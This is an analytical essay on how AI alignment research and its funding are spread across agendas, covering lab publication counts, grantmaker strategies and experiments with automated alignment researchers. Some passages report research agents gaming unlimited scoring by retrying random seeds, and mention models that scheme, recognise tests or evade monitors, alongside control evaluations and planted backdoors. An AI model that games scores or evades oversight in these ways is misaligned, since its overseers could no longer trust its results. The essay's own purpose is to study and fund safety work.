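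Anthropic runs a similar fellowship, with close mentorship and about $15,000 a month for computing power. Such programmes can still produce surprising results. In one project, fellows had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model also came to prefer owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. Misalignment could spread in the same way, even through filtered data. This discovery didn't require a radically new agenda, although the fellows did need models they could train.

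### What the laboratories publish

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one topic. To predict which topics would grow, they considered whether work on each would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Topic | Papers | Prediction in 2024 |
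|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Stays common |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Stays common |
| Robustness | 10 | Stays common |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Stays common |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some growth |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little growth |
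| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Some growth |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little growth |

Human feedback and interpretability made up 63% of the papers, and the first four topics made up 86%. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, so the total for all three companies partly reflects one company's priorities. "Safety by design" means alternatives to current ways of building AI, including agent foundations and systems with mathematical proofs of safety. Model organisms are AI systems that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour.

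The predictions have been partly right. Anthropic now publishes research on control, as Delaney and colleagues thought a company might if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. But model organisms have become more important than they expected. Anthropic has published several such projects, and DeepMind's interpretability team uses deliberately trained models for some of its proxy tasks. Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic might be an exception, but commercial incentives seem to have been less of an obstacle than they feared.

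The count covers only published papers and misses some of those. Companies may keep work on robustness secret because it could help attackers. Some relevant DeepMind papers on interactions between AI systems didn't meet the search criteria, so the zero for multi-agent safety is too low. The count also gives a paper that took two people a month the same weight as one that took twenty people a year.

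It's even harder to learn from publications how much of a laboratory's total effort goes to safety. In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. Safety's share seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, but these figures can't be used to rank the three companies. The analysis left out posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and laboratories rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. DeepMind also publishes a lot of ordinary science, which makes its safety share look smaller.

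Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of the high-risk topics they listed for deployed AI, such as misinformation, medical uses and persuasion. They probably missed some papers because they searched titles and abstracts for keywords. But their result suggests that a company could pursue many alignment agendas and still learn little about how its products affect people.

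### Products and access

Commercial incentives explain part of this pattern. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its developer, so the company benefits immediately, whereas debate may need years more research. Systems that are safe by design might be less capable than their competitors, at least at first. If AI systems from several companies cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, which weakens each company's reason to study such accidents. A company that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory may also be easier to sue if the same danger later harms a customer.

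Access to models also narrows laboratories' research, even if they ignore profit. A laboratory that looks for work where it has an advantage will usually choose experiments on frontier models. Each laboratory may be right to do so, but their projects then tend to succeed or fail together, because they all depend on the same assumption about what dangerous AI will look like.

Laboratories reply that their research is useful because they work closely with real systems. Anthropic argues that research on interpretability and training requires more access than customers get, and that someone has to know how to build new safety methods into products quickly. OpenAI similarly says that much safety work has to be closely tied to building and releasing models. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 support this. The problem arose in a new frontier model, and correcting it the same way required access to the model's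 internal activity, which an outsider who could only send prompts would not have had.

Training on human feedback is another example. Some people doubt whether it counts as safety research, since it also makes money. Anthropic says it does, because later methods built on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself according to written principles. That's a fair defence of this one technique, but companies had a commercial reason to keep improving it. A method without commercial value might never have had the same chance to prove useful.

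Integration also makes results harder for outsiders to check, because companies have records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, while independent researchers mostly don't. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a pilot exercise, which gave each company some outside scrutiny. Laboratories could go further by letting independent teams work with the internals of recent models. This would carry some security risk and might produce embarrassing findings, but researchers with no product to improve could then try methods that the companies have little reason to develop.

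## How have funders balanced breadth against depth?

How broadly a funder supports alignment research depends partly on how it chooses grants. Some funders wait for applications, some decide what is missing and recruit people to build it, and one gives each of several outside judges a share of the budget.

### Coefficient Giving's list of 21 areas

In 2025, Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders and then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas (Open Philanthropy, 2025). It starred its favourites and put a dagger beside the areas where it would set a high bar. It asked applicants with several possible topics to avoid the daggered areas and, ideally, choose a starred one.

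The call was therefore broad but ranked research areas in three tiers, a reasonable compromise for a funder that has little idea how to order the areas within each tier.

Four of the starred areas were:

- **Misbehaviour in current models:** finding inputs that lead a language model to competently pursue a goal its developers tried to forbid.
- **Control evaluations:** having a red team make a model attempt sabotage while a blue team tries to get useful work out of it safely.
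- **Backdoors:** deliberately building models that misbehave on certain inputs, to see whether existing methods can catch or fix them.
- **Alternatives to adversarial training:** finding better ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour than training it on the inputs that provoke it.

Some of these would probably fail for different reasons. Control relies partly on monitors, and Open Philanthropy thought relying on them too heavily was risky because a model might evade them. For the fourth area, it accepted only methods that make a single model behave better without a monitor. If a laboratory used both kinds of method, one might work where the other failed.

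Backdoors could also provide the kind of test that makes breadth more useful. Researchers plant the fault themselves, so they know it is there and can agree that a method has failed if it doesn't find it. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises on its own in training.

All four areas concern language models, so they share the assumption that dangerous systems will resemble current ones. Open Philanthropy also defined success quite specifically. For instance, a method for making a model forget dangerous facts had to work even against someone with full access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Such conditions rule out some projects but make the remaining ones easier to compare.

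### Recruiting people to fill gaps

By May 2026, Coefficient Giving had closed the call. It expected powerful AI sooner than before and wanted to spend more staff time on active grantmaking, in which staff work out what an area needs, outline a project, search for a founder, and help that person set it up quickly.

Coefficient Giving made this change because nobody had sent good applications for many of the gaps it considered most important. Its examples included the need for a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better technology for monitoring models' written reasoning. It said it would have preferred to keep the call open too, but didn't have enough staff.

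Founders could still apply for funding after the call closed. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reported that Coefficient Giving was launching Project Tailwind, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety organisations. It offered up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale. Founders could choose from a list of ideas, so the project was something of a compromise between an open call and active grantmaking.

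Active grantmaking can broaden a field, because a funder that only reads applications can't support work that nobody proposes. But the funder has to notice the gap first. Adam Shimi's incubator Refine looked for people whose ideas he couldn't have predicted, whereas Coefficient Giving mostly looks for people to carry out an idea it already has. If its staff all expect future AI to resemble current language models, they are unlikely to recruit anyone to prepare for something else, though someone with an unusual view of the problem might have answered an open call.

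The gaps it named are also mostly in the institutions and tools that surround alignment research. Filling them makes sense if safety depends on several things going right at once, but doesn't give the field a competing account of the alignment problem.

### Whether simpler grants would be faster

Finding a founder takes much longer than renewing a grant. Suppose a grantmaker can renew a $2 million grant in 30 hours, or spend 600 hours creating an organisation that receives $5 million. The grantmaker moves about $67,000 per hour by renewing and about $8,300 per hour by creating the organisation. If staff time is scarce and money is plentiful, creating the organisation is the better use of time only if each dollar it receives does more than eight times as much good as a dollar of the renewed grant.

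Coefficient Giving was short of staff. It expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It thought a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer would usually leave millions of dollars unspent for another year.

One commenter found this puzzling. He had sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives people a month or two to investigate applicants and then moves millions of dollars on their advice. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He argued that either such quick decisions work, in which case Coefficient Giving could make them too, or they don't, in which case SFF is doing harm and should stop.

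A Coefficient Giving grantmaker gave several reasons why a good organisation might still need money:

- It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving expects from its other grants.
- It may have found new uses for money since its last grant.
- It may be waiting for Coefficient Giving to review its next one.

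He added that the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which require more time and knowledge than choosing among applications.

The reply explains why Coefficient Giving might deliberately underfund some organisations. But its third and fourth reasons partly support the objection, since more people working on simple renewals would clear the queue sooner. The critic's choice between "easy" and "harmful" is also too stark, because a month may be long enough to judge a well-known organisation but not to design a new one and find someone to run it. Coefficient Giving could use temporary evaluators for renewals and keep its permanent staff for harder work, although someone would still have to manage the temporary evaluators.

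Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. SFF could then avoid mistaking a deliberate refusal for an oversight. SFF's evaluators might start deferring to Coefficient Giving, but they could reduce this risk by recording their own scores before they see the explanation.

### The UK Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to attract researchers from other disciplines. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. It divides these goals into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so a mathematician can go straight to the mathematics. People can also propose projects that aren't on the list.

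The Alignment Project said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". This is a sensible policy for a fund much smaller than Coefficient Giving.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute judged each application on its relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 to fund, about one in thirteen of all applications.

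The large number of applications shows that many people outside the usual groups would work on alignment if paid. We can't tell from it how many good projects went unfunded, since some of the roughly 700 applications that missed the shortlist were presumably weak. It is also consistent with Coefficient Giving's complaint about a lack of good applications, because hundreds of people can apply to one fund without any of them proposing the particular work another funder wants.

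The Institute described three of the winners to show the range:

- Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing Scientist AI, the system that answers questions without pursuing goals. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are using the economics of rules and incentives to study how to control AI systems, including what those systems should remember or forget.
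- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

These projects look fairly independent of one another. The economists' results could still be useful if a new architecture replaced the transformer, and the training method might help even if Scientist AI proved impractical. But the Institute picked these examples for their variety, so the other 57 projects may be more alike.

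The selection process may also have excluded some unusual ideas. A proposal like Mario Capecchi's gene-targeting project would have scored badly on feasibility, although high marks for innovation might have made up for it.

By February 2026, the Project had £27 million, including OpenAI's £5.6 million. If all of it went to the 60 winners, the average grant would be £450,000. That could support a small team for a couple of years, but probably not an agenda that needs many engineers or a lot of computing power.

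A fund that starts many small projects gets much of its benefit later, when it can expand those that do well. In February, the UK AI Security Institute planned to open another round of *The Alignment Project* in the summer. By August, *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the Institute expected to run other academic grants. Without a second round or a successor, the most promising of the 60 projects will need another funder to expand them. Finding one may be difficult, since many of the projects are in areas that the Project chose because the AI safety community underrates them.

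### How the S-process works

SFF distributes money mostly for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Instead of asking a panel to agree on a list of grants, it uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* describes it as a series of meetings supported by an app. In outline, it works like this:

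1. Tallinn chooses a group of recommenders. In 2021, he looked for a variety of perspectives and a mixture of new and returning people, and left part of the choice to chance.
2. Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do for each applicant. This estimate is a curve that falls as the applicant receives more money.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
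4. Tallinn makes similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much of the budget each of them controls.
5. The app takes turns on the recommenders' behalf. In 2021, each turn gave $1,000 to whichever applicant that recommender thought would do the most good with it, after counting the money it had already received.
6. Tallinn makes any final changes.

An invented example shows how this differs from averaging the recommenders' scores. Three recommenders control $100,000 each, and three projects, P, Q and X, can each use up to $150,000. For simplicity, every dollar up to that limit is equally valuable. The first two recommenders think X is worthless, but the third prefers it to everything else.

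| Project | Value per dollar, by recommender | Average value | Grant if the average decides | Grant under the S-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8, 8, 4 | 6.7 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Q | 6, 6, 3 | 5.0 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| X | 0, 0, 10 | 3.3 | $0 | $100,000 |

Under the S-process, the third recommender gives everything to X. The other two fully fund P and then give what they have left to Q. X gets $100,000 although most of the group thinks it is worthless.

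The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intended this result. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the S-process favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that excite all of them. Kuhn thought a community spreads its risk when its members weigh the evidence differently, and the S-process lets each recommender direct some money according to their own judgement.

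### Whether it protects minority bets

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists about $34 million in recommended grants and shows how much came from each track. The fund had twelve recommenders that year, six in a main track, three in a track concerned with freedom and three in one concerned with fairness. It also used an artificial thirteenth recommender that averaged everyone's curves.

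Of the nearly 90 grants it lists, 33 had support from the human recommenders in only one track. Together they came to about $5.5 million, or 16% of the total. MIRI, the most striking case, was due $1,607,000, with $1,561,000 from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track, and nothing from the other two sources.

The app counts money an applicant has already received, so the artificial recommender may have given MIRI nothing because the freedom track had already given it plenty. MIRI might therefore still have received money if SFF had followed the average opinion. The same uncertainty applies to the other grants that came from only one track. A few people's enthusiasm was enough for a large grant, but we can't infer from the figures that everyone else thought the grant was a mistake.

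Most of MIRI's grant was also a matching pledge, which SFF would pay only if other donors gave too. One track's support was enough to win the pledge, but MIRI had to persuade donors outside SFF before it could collect all the money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund later calculated who would have received an extra $15 million from Tallinn in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). MIRI would have received only another $160,000, while the AI evaluation organisation METR would have received $1,210,000. Small donors should find this calculation useful, because the projects with the strongest supporters are not always the ones that most need additional money.

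The protection also depends on Tallinn, because his curves determine how much money each recommender controls. In 2025, the three freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, although SFF had expected $2–4 million. The three fairness recommenders directed only $1.8 million. On average, each freedom recommender had nearly eight times as much to give as each fairness recommender, so a minority view got much more money if it belonged to someone whose judgement Tallinn trusted.

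A process that protects good projects with only minority support will also protect some bad ones. Suppose each of twelve recommenders independently has a 20% chance of backing a good but unusual project and a 5% chance of backing a bad one. At least one will back the good project 93% of the time and the bad one 46% of the time. If a grant needed a majority of seven, the group would almost never fund the bad project, but it would fund the good one only 0.4% of the time.

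If there were ten bad projects for every good one, the S-process in this example would fund about five bad projects for each good one. That may be acceptable if bad projects only waste money and a good one might prevent a catastrophe, but it is much harder to accept if some of the bad projects do harm. The majority can try to persuade an enthusiastic recommender during the discussions but can't veto a grant, so Tallinn provides the final check.

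Recommenders also have little time to notice their mistakes. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, says he could not seriously investigate every exciting application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. The problem grew worse the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after a preliminary filter. SFF expected recommenders to spend about 30 hours on the whole process, which would allow about nine minutes per application if they did nothing but read. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time.

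People tend to trust familiar names when they are rushed. In the 2021 round, most of the money went to organisations that were explicitly part of the effective altruism movement, and one recommender thought that reputations and relationships within the movement had strongly influenced the choices. Twelve recommenders who rely on the same reputations will disagree less than twelve who judge independently.

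The shape of the curves could also hurt small projects. In 2021, the app's default curve had the value of each additional dollar fall in a straight line, reaching zero at the last dollar a project could use. If a three-person theory group asked for only the $100,000 it could use, the next dollar would look half as valuable as the first once it had received $50,000, and it might never get the rest. A project that could use $1 million would not reach that point until it had received $500,000. Recommenders could adjust the curves, but groups still had a reason to ask for more than they needed.

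Some small theory groups still did well. In 2025, SFF recommended $258,000 for John Wentworth's research and $244,000 in two grants for a network of people working on agent foundations. Recommenders from both the main and freedom tracks backed this funding, so support within SFF for the field's minority agendas is not always limited to a few people.

### How few funders supply most of the money

Rough estimates from mid-2026 show how unevenly philanthropic money for AI safety is divided.

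| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

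Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information. The same money may appear twice if one funder gave it to another, and the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving leaves out unpublished grants. The table covers policy, training and other safety work as well as alignment research, but not government funding or what AI companies spend on their own staff.

Even so, these errors are too small to close the gap. Coefficient Giving supplied about 74% of the 2025 total in the table, nearly seven times as much as Longview. The concentration of funding can be summarised by dividing one by the sum of the funders' squared shares, which gives 2 when two funders each supply half the money. The result for 2025 is about 1.8, so funding was more concentrated than that. On the 2026 estimates, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 56% and the result would rise to about 2.6.

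Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That single grant is slightly more than SFF expected to distribute in its whole 2025 round.

### Variety of grants and variety of deciders

Coefficient Giving and Manifund had similar grant counts in 2025, with 226 published by Coefficient Giving and about 234 made by Manifund, but Coefficient Giving's grants were roughly 70 times larger on average. Manifund lets individual regrantors choose what to fund, so its $6 million may reflect more independent judgements than its size suggests. But its grants average about $26,000, which can start a project but rarely sustain one.

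The Alignment Project has 16 backers, including governments, companies and charities, but a single selection process decided which applicants received funding. SFF's 2025 round was nearly the opposite, with one funder and twelve people who could each direct some of his budget. An applicant with an unusual idea probably benefited more from having twelve chances to find a supporter than from having 16 organisations contribute the money.

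Coefficient Giving can fund a wide range of work even if a narrow group of people chooses it. Its list of 21 areas was broad, and the roughly 70 people it has working on AI safety presumably disagree about many things. But they work within a common strategy, and a project they reject can't easily find a comparable amount of money elsewhere. They may also have similar backgrounds. When one of its grantmakers named four colleagues as examples of successful early-career hires, a commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

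New funders may not bring new judgements. Mowshowitz expects many employees and investors of AI companies to start giving large amounts after those companies go public. He fears that by default they will choose safe, familiar charities or hand the decision to cautious regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to try to avoid this. It opens the S-process to anyone giving at least $100,000 a year. These donors can follow its evaluators, bring their own, or choose grants directly.

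It also lets evaluators specialise instead of reading every application, which should help with SFF's shortage of time. Whether it makes the field's decisions more varied will depend on whose judgement the new donors rely on. Fifty donors who follow the same three evaluators would add a lot of money but very little independent judgement, and some of those evaluators, including Mowshowitz, already advise SFF. Donors who bring in a statistician or an economist from outside the usual circles would add more variety, even if they gave less.

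The funders' wealth is correlated too. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, though Stan notes that this is a projection. Money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how investors value those companies. Chen (2026) reports in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since listed. Chen also suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is already tied to AI.

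If AI valuations crashed, several of the largest funders might have to cut their grants in the same year, even if they had chosen very different work to fund. One of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That is plausible if the crash came from a real slowdown in research. But share prices can also collapse while the technology keeps improving, as happened to internet companies after 2000, and alignment researchers would then lose funding they still needed.

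## Does automated research change the choice?

Most of the arithmetic so far assumes that researchers are scarce. They would be much less scarce if AI systems could do alignment research, and people draw two opposite conclusions from this.

One view is that the field should concentrate on building AI systems that can do alignment research, because they could then pursue every other agenda. OpenAI's Superalignment team took this approach. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines the plan before criticising it. In this plan, a laboratory builds AI agents that can run alignment experiments and confirms that they aren't scheming. Each generation of agents then helps to show that the next is safe, and people hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at all the relevant work.

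The other conclusion is that cheap AI labour lets the field try many agendas now. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far too few people to pursue all the research directions they find exciting. If agents took over the well-specified problems, people could spend more time on vaguer and riskier ones.

A field could concentrate on building one kind of automated researcher and then use it to pursue many agendas. The disagreement over many agendas or few is then about what people should work on until the automated researcher works.

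### Building the researcher first

Suppose ten people have four years to solve a problem. If they work on it directly, they do 40 researcher-years of work. They could instead spend the first two years trying to build an automated researcher. If they succeed, they become ten times as productive and do the equivalent of 200 researcher-years of work in the remaining two years, but if they fail, they have 20 researcher-years left.

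If the goal is to maximize the expected amount of research, trying automation first is worthwhile when it has more than an 11% chance of working. But research has diminishing returns, which raises this threshold. If n researcher-years solve the problem with probability 1 − exp(−0.02n), direct work succeeds 55% of the time, and trying automation first is better only if it has at least a 34% chance of working.

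Alignment researchers may not need to build the agents themselves, though. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), frontier models already help develop their successors, but it is not yet clear whether they can help alignment researchers as much. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep improving these agents. An alignment funder might therefore do more good by working out which alignment tasks agents can do, and how to check the results, than by paying for better agents.

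Relying on one kind of agent would also make otherwise separate agendas more likely to fail together, because a flaw that the agent's developers miss could affect every agenda at once.

### Problems with a score

Wen and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the strong model does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

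This probably overstates the agents' advantage, because they could submit unlimited answers for scoring. Some kept trying random seeds and picked the best result. The highest-scoring method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

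Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten failures that public tests can measure. The ten were caving in to a user's mistaken belief, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deceiving people, making claims a source doesn't support, social bias, violating privacy, exploiting a proxy for what the user wants, and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the process went like this:

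1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor checked the code. Methods could not use test data or learn from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The overall score was zero unless the model improved on every test, and a significant loss of general ability disqualified the method.
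5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. Each person had up to eight hours, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

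Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried again and again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all the methods were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 would look about eight points better than it was, and the best of four human ideas only three. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so some of the ideas may have needed debugging that the people had no chance to do.

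A second experiment is more informative about what people add. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents improve it. These did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. On problems like these, an experienced researcher's suggestion seems to add little to what agents can find in the literature.

The agents may also be useful on much larger models. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. Anthropic cautions that it didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

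All this work closely resembles iterative alignment, the agenda that already had the most people. So far, there is weaker evidence that automation can provide cheap labour for the agendas that are shorter of it.

### Problems without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to two agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question each. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differs from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

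The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer said the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work.

Both agents explored too little. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It got some positive results from the first method and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their drafts were not good enough, and they mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

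More agents of the same kind might not fix these failures, since a shortage of labour didn't cause them. However, the experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches to the questions and knew that an AI had written the results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may well do better.

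### Agendas that dispute the target

Suppose an automated research agent halves the rate at which a model lies in tests. Someone who works on iterative alignment would probably call this progress. A control researcher would want to know whether the model had learned to recognise the tests. Someone in agent foundations might reply that nobody has yet defined what an honest agent is. The research agent can't resolve this by lowering the rate further, because the researchers disagree about what the rate means.

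Researchers can turn some of these objections into further tests. When Chen and colleagues experimented on larger models, they rejected any method that made a model better at noticing when it was being tested. But this works only for objections that someone can state precisely and measure. Chen and colleagues also accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

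Bowkis and colleagues think alignment involves many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment shows about a much stronger system. They expect AI-generated research to contain errors that people miss, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training an agent on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

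Another such task is combining evidence from studies that share an assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and agents write ten papers about it. Each paper has an 80% chance of concluding that the model is safe if it is safe, and a 40% chance if it is scheming. If all ten conclude that it is safe and their errors are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to 0.1%.

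Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption that makes each as likely to report a favourable result for a scheming model as for a safe one. The probability of scheming after ten favourable papers is then about 9%. If agents produced a thousand more papers with the same assumption, it would still be about 9%. A single study that didn't rely on the assumption could provide more evidence than all of them.

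Bowkis and colleagues say that choosing which research directions to support is also hard to supervise. Automation therefore doesn't remove the difficulty in step 2 of the argument for pluralism. Agents could work on all 70 agendas, but someone would still have to decide which had succeeded.

### Whether many copies would explore

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that diverse teams of AI agents are more likely to produce deep breakthroughs than one superintelligent agent. Besides the benefits already described for human communities, they think some agents could follow the evidence cautiously while others tried unlikely ideas, two approaches that are hard for one researcher to combine. They think AI agents would gain at least as much from diverse teams as people do, with fewer of the drawbacks of working in groups.

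Their evidence comes from formal models and the history of science, including the Zollman models and the ulcer case, not from experiments on teams of AI researchers. The argument also needs agents that really differ, and a thousand copies of one model may provide a thousand times the labour without much more variety.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared human papers with 219,655 research ideas from five language models and five ways of organising them. All were told to be novel. Tang and Yang represented the meaning of each idea as a list of numbers, then measured the average distance between ideas in the same research area. It was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were about 7.5% less spread out. They also stayed closer to the papers they started from than later human work did.

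Combining models helped only a little, since the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range of ideas, so a lack of capability doesn't seem to explain the narrowness. AI ideas were more concentrated than human papers in all of the twelve fields except mathematics.

Some of the 7.5% gap could come from similar wording rather than similar ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in earlier research, which had treated answers to the same prompt as converging if their similarity exceeded 0.8. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still exceeded that threshold. Pairs in the earlier research exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the convergence was probably real.

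Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time. About 80% of the answers used a river, but the rest included many rarer comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. If the same is true of research ideas, a laboratory might easily get more variety from its agents by changing their prompts.

Evidence on whether variety helps automated alignment researchers is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few methods, while agents that started from different directions improved faster and reached a higher final score. Chen and colleagues' agents also converged: 98% of their methods for addressing a model's tendency to cave in to users trained the model on its own better answers. But wider exploration was not associated with better scores, and starting five agents from different human ideas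 didn't help.

These results may be compatible. Chen and colleagues chose widely studied failures, so the literature probably already contained a good starting point, and refining it was more useful than looking for another. Crowding would do more harm on a problem that nobody knows how to approach, which is how supporters of pluralism see alignment.

A laboratory can also assign an unpopular agenda more easily to an agent than to a human researcher. But agents don't always follow such instructions. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring, and the agents still settled on an approach too soon. Letting agents talk to each other can make this worse. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) notes that groups of language models can lose variety when their interactions lead them to converge too early, much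 like Zollman's well-connected doctors.

### How much computing power is left for safety

Automated researchers need computing power, which companies also want for other purposes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that initially gives 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, its AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts.

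If the company wants to do more safety research, it can take computing power from customers or from capability research. Customers would lose some services immediately. Slowing capability research would give safety researchers more time, but customers would wait longer for better models and for the computing power freed when capability research ends. In Gan's main scenario, taking computing power from customers sacrifices less if they would eventually receive more than 63.5% of the total. Below that share, the company should take some from capability research too.

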